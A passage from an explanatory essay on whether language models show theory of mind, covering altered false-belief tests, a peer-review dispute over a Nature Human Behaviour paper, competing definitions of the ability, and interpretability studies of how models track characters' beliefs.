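| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is on the container instead of in it | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-4 got 97.5% on the original stories but did worse than an older model on three altered versions of the task. This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 often followed the usual plot instead of the details. Shapira and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that training newer models to be helpful may lead them to treat every detail in a prompt as important.

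Ullman had assumed that the changes wouldn't trouble anyone with theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this with 757 people and found that the participants also failed half of the altered tasks. According to their replies published by Nature Human Behaviour, people did badly when the character could learn the truth only after coming back into the room, for example by seeing through a glass box. They did better when the character knew the truth before returning.

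GPT-4's scores in the study by Shapira and colleagues show the same split. It got most questions right when the character already knew, and none when the character had to look. One possible reason is that "Where will he look?" can refer to the moment before he sees anything, when the old place is a sensible answer. The similarity is limited, since models did much worse than people overall, as Hu and colleagues note.

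All five model set-ups in the January 2026 study by de Haan and colleagues got the story about the flower on top of the chest wrong. People find this kind of story hard too, and de Haan and colleagues tested no people, so the wrong answers alone are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. Claude's remark that this was a "classic false belief task" is stronger evidence, because it suggests that Claude relied on the familiar plot.

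Shapira and colleagues propose that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. By this rule, many of the 757 people wouldn't have it either. A better test would compare which versions people and models fail, and how often.

### The reviewers' dispute

Nature Human Behaviour sent the paper by Strachan and colleagues to two specialists in GPT models and one in theory of mind. One of the GPT specialists thought the experiments "conclusively demonstrate theory of mind capabilities at human level for GPT-4". The theory-of-mind specialist regarded success on published tests as "more of a sanity check" and didn't think the paper could be revised enough for the journal.

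This reviewer wanted stories that changed the logic of the task as well as the names and objects. In the reviewer's example, Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth. While Anna is away, Beth only thinks about taking the tickets out. After Anna comes back, Beth moves them to the front pocket. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the side pocket. The reviewer counted this as an error, presumably because Anna was there when Beth moved the tickets. But the story doesn't mention whether Anna was watching, so GPT-4's answer isn't clearly wrong.

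The authors replied that the tests were a reliable benchmark because psychologists had validated them in people. They also added the altered false-belief tasks and reported that people failed half of them. The reviewer was not persuaded, because validation in people doesn't rule out memorisation by a model. Returning to the multiplication example, the reviewer said that if a machine is said to have learned to multiply but fails new problems, pointing out that people make mistakes too is no defence. The reviewer asked, "Are we now talking about competence, or performance?" and whether people and models went wrong in the same way.

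The authors answered that they had designed their faux pas variants to find out why models succeed or fail. They added that failures on the altered false-belief tasks were hard to interpret, because a model might fail by not considering what transparency means. The reviewer had already objected that the original task also depends on physical knowledge, since a child has to understand that Sally can't see into a room she has left.

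This reply is convincing for the faux pas test but doesn't settle the matter for the Strange Stories. For that test, the researchers added only four new stories with the same logic as the old ones, so they had no comparable way to find out why GPT-4 succeeded. The published abstract claims less than the enthusiastic reviewer wanted, describing behaviour "consistent with the outputs of mentalistic inference in humans".

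### Three views of what counts as theory of mind

Researchers disagree partly about what "theory of mind" means. Some count reliable performance as the ability itself. We usually judge people this way, accepting that a child understands a lie without examining the child's brain. Kosinski argued that if models pass the tests, we must either grant that they have theory of mind or stop trusting the tests.

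Hu and colleagues answer with an example based on the mirror test, which an animal or child passes by touching its own forehead after seeing a red dot there in its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, and the test could still be valid for children. A defender of the performance view can reply that the robot would fail if someone moved the dot to its shoulder. This is a good reply, but it makes the view depend on success across many varied situations, which eight published stories can't establish.

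Hu and colleagues prefer to ask whether a model uses the same computations as people. On one account, people have a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they reason backwards from an action to the thoughts behind it. On other accounts, they imagine what they would do themselves, or infer a mental state directly from visible cues. Researchers haven't settled which account is right, so nobody can yet specify what a model would have to do to match the human process. A more practical requirement is that the model internally tracks who believes what and why, and uses this to answer.

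Ullman, like Shapira and colleagues, thinks models' success probably comes from learned story patterns. He rejects Kosinski's dilemma because what we conclude from a test can reasonably depend on what we know about whoever took it. Children encounter far less text than language models do, so they have much less opportunity to learn the answers.

To illustrate how much this matters, I'll use invented numbers. Suppose that before the test we think there is a 50% chance that the test-taker has the ability, and that anyone who has it passes 90% of the time.

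| Test-taker | Chance of passing without the ability | Probability of having it after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 5% | 95% (0.9/0.95) |
| Model, published stories | 80% | 53% (0.9/1.7) |
| Model, new stories | 30% | 75% (0.9/1.2) |

A pass on published stories hardly changes our view of the model, but a pass on new ones is stronger evidence. Ullman would start from a probability much lower than one half, because people readily see minds where there are none.

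*TactfulToM* adopts the related rule that if surface patterns or word associations can explain a correct answer, researchers should prefer that explanation. This is a sensible starting assumption, but it isn't evidence that the model used such patterns. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites a study whose results suggest that models may be able to solve current tests without explicitly simulating mental states as people do. If so, a high score would be weaker evidence that a model simulates mental states in this way, but that would not show how any particular model answers.

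The objection that a model is only using a learned pattern is strong if the pattern is narrow, but weakens as the pattern becomes more general. The pattern could be a memorised answer to the tank story, or the general rule that someone who expects a lie will search the other place. A model that applied this rule correctly in unfamiliar stories would be doing much of what we mean by understanding a double bluff, and people may well learn such rules from experience too.

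### Evidence from inside models

Some developers publish their models' parameters, which lets researchers examine how a model gets from the story to its answer. These models process text in layers. At each layer, they hold a list of numbers for every word fragment, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier fragments to later ones.

Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to read a character's belief from these numbers. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that this worked for many attention heads in models that process video as well as text. Some heads distinguished what the main character believed from what an all-knowing observer would believe. But a probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether a model uses it, researchers have to change the numbers and see whether the answer changes.

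Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this with three models, including Meta's Llama-3-70B, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla goes first and pours tea.

The researchers ran the model on both stories, then copied the numbers at the last position before the answer from the second run into the first. Copying them from a late layer changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying them from the middle layers changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the middle layers hold a reference to "the first drink mentioned" and later layers look up what that drink is, since in the first story it is beer.

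The researchers also added sentences stating whether one character could see what the other did. When they copied the model's internal numbers for "can see" into a story where the character couldn't see, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. This is strong evidence that, in these stories, the model works out beliefs from who did and saw what rather than just associating words. But they analysed only questions that the model answered correctly, so their results don't show how often it succeeds.

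In November 2026, Sahin, Webb and Frankland asked in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* whether such processes are specific to minds. One of their comparisons was with a false photograph. If someone photographs a ball in a basket and then moves the ball to a box, the photograph is out of date, just as Sally's belief is, but understanding this doesn't require thinking about a mind. Working mainly with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, they found a group of attention heads that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group that retrieves the answer. These mechanisms are not specific to beliefs, although Sahin and colleagues leave open whether other mechanisms are.

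These results make it unlikely that models solve simple false-belief stories only by memorising them, but they also suggest that much of the processing models use isn't specific to reasoning about minds. Whether that counts against a model depends partly on how people solve the stories. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* suggests that the Strange Stories may partly measure a general ability to switch between perspectives, so a model's use of a general mechanism isn't enough to rule out theory of mind.

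None of these three studies examines deception stories. To explain the captured soldier's answer, a model has to represent what the captors expect him to do and how he exploits that expectation, which takes more than tracking who saw which drink. A mechanism that handles the drink stories may play some part in this, but we can't infer that from those stories alone.

The same methods could test this. Researchers could write two versions of the tank story, one in which the captors expect a lie and one in which they trust the prisoner, and copy the model's internal numbers for that sentence from one version to the other. If the model uses the captors' expectation, its explanation should change accordingly. Llama-3-70B would be a good candidate, because Li and colleagues gave what is apparently the same model full marks on all seven of their stories. Outside researchers can't do this with GPT-4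 or GPT-5, because OpenAI has not published their parameters.

Researchers could also switch off the attention heads that track beliefs and give the model both the mental-state and the nature stories. This could recreate the gap between scores that makes control stories informative in people. If only the mental-state scores fell, the model would depend on those heads specifically for stories about minds. If both fell, the heads would have a more general function.
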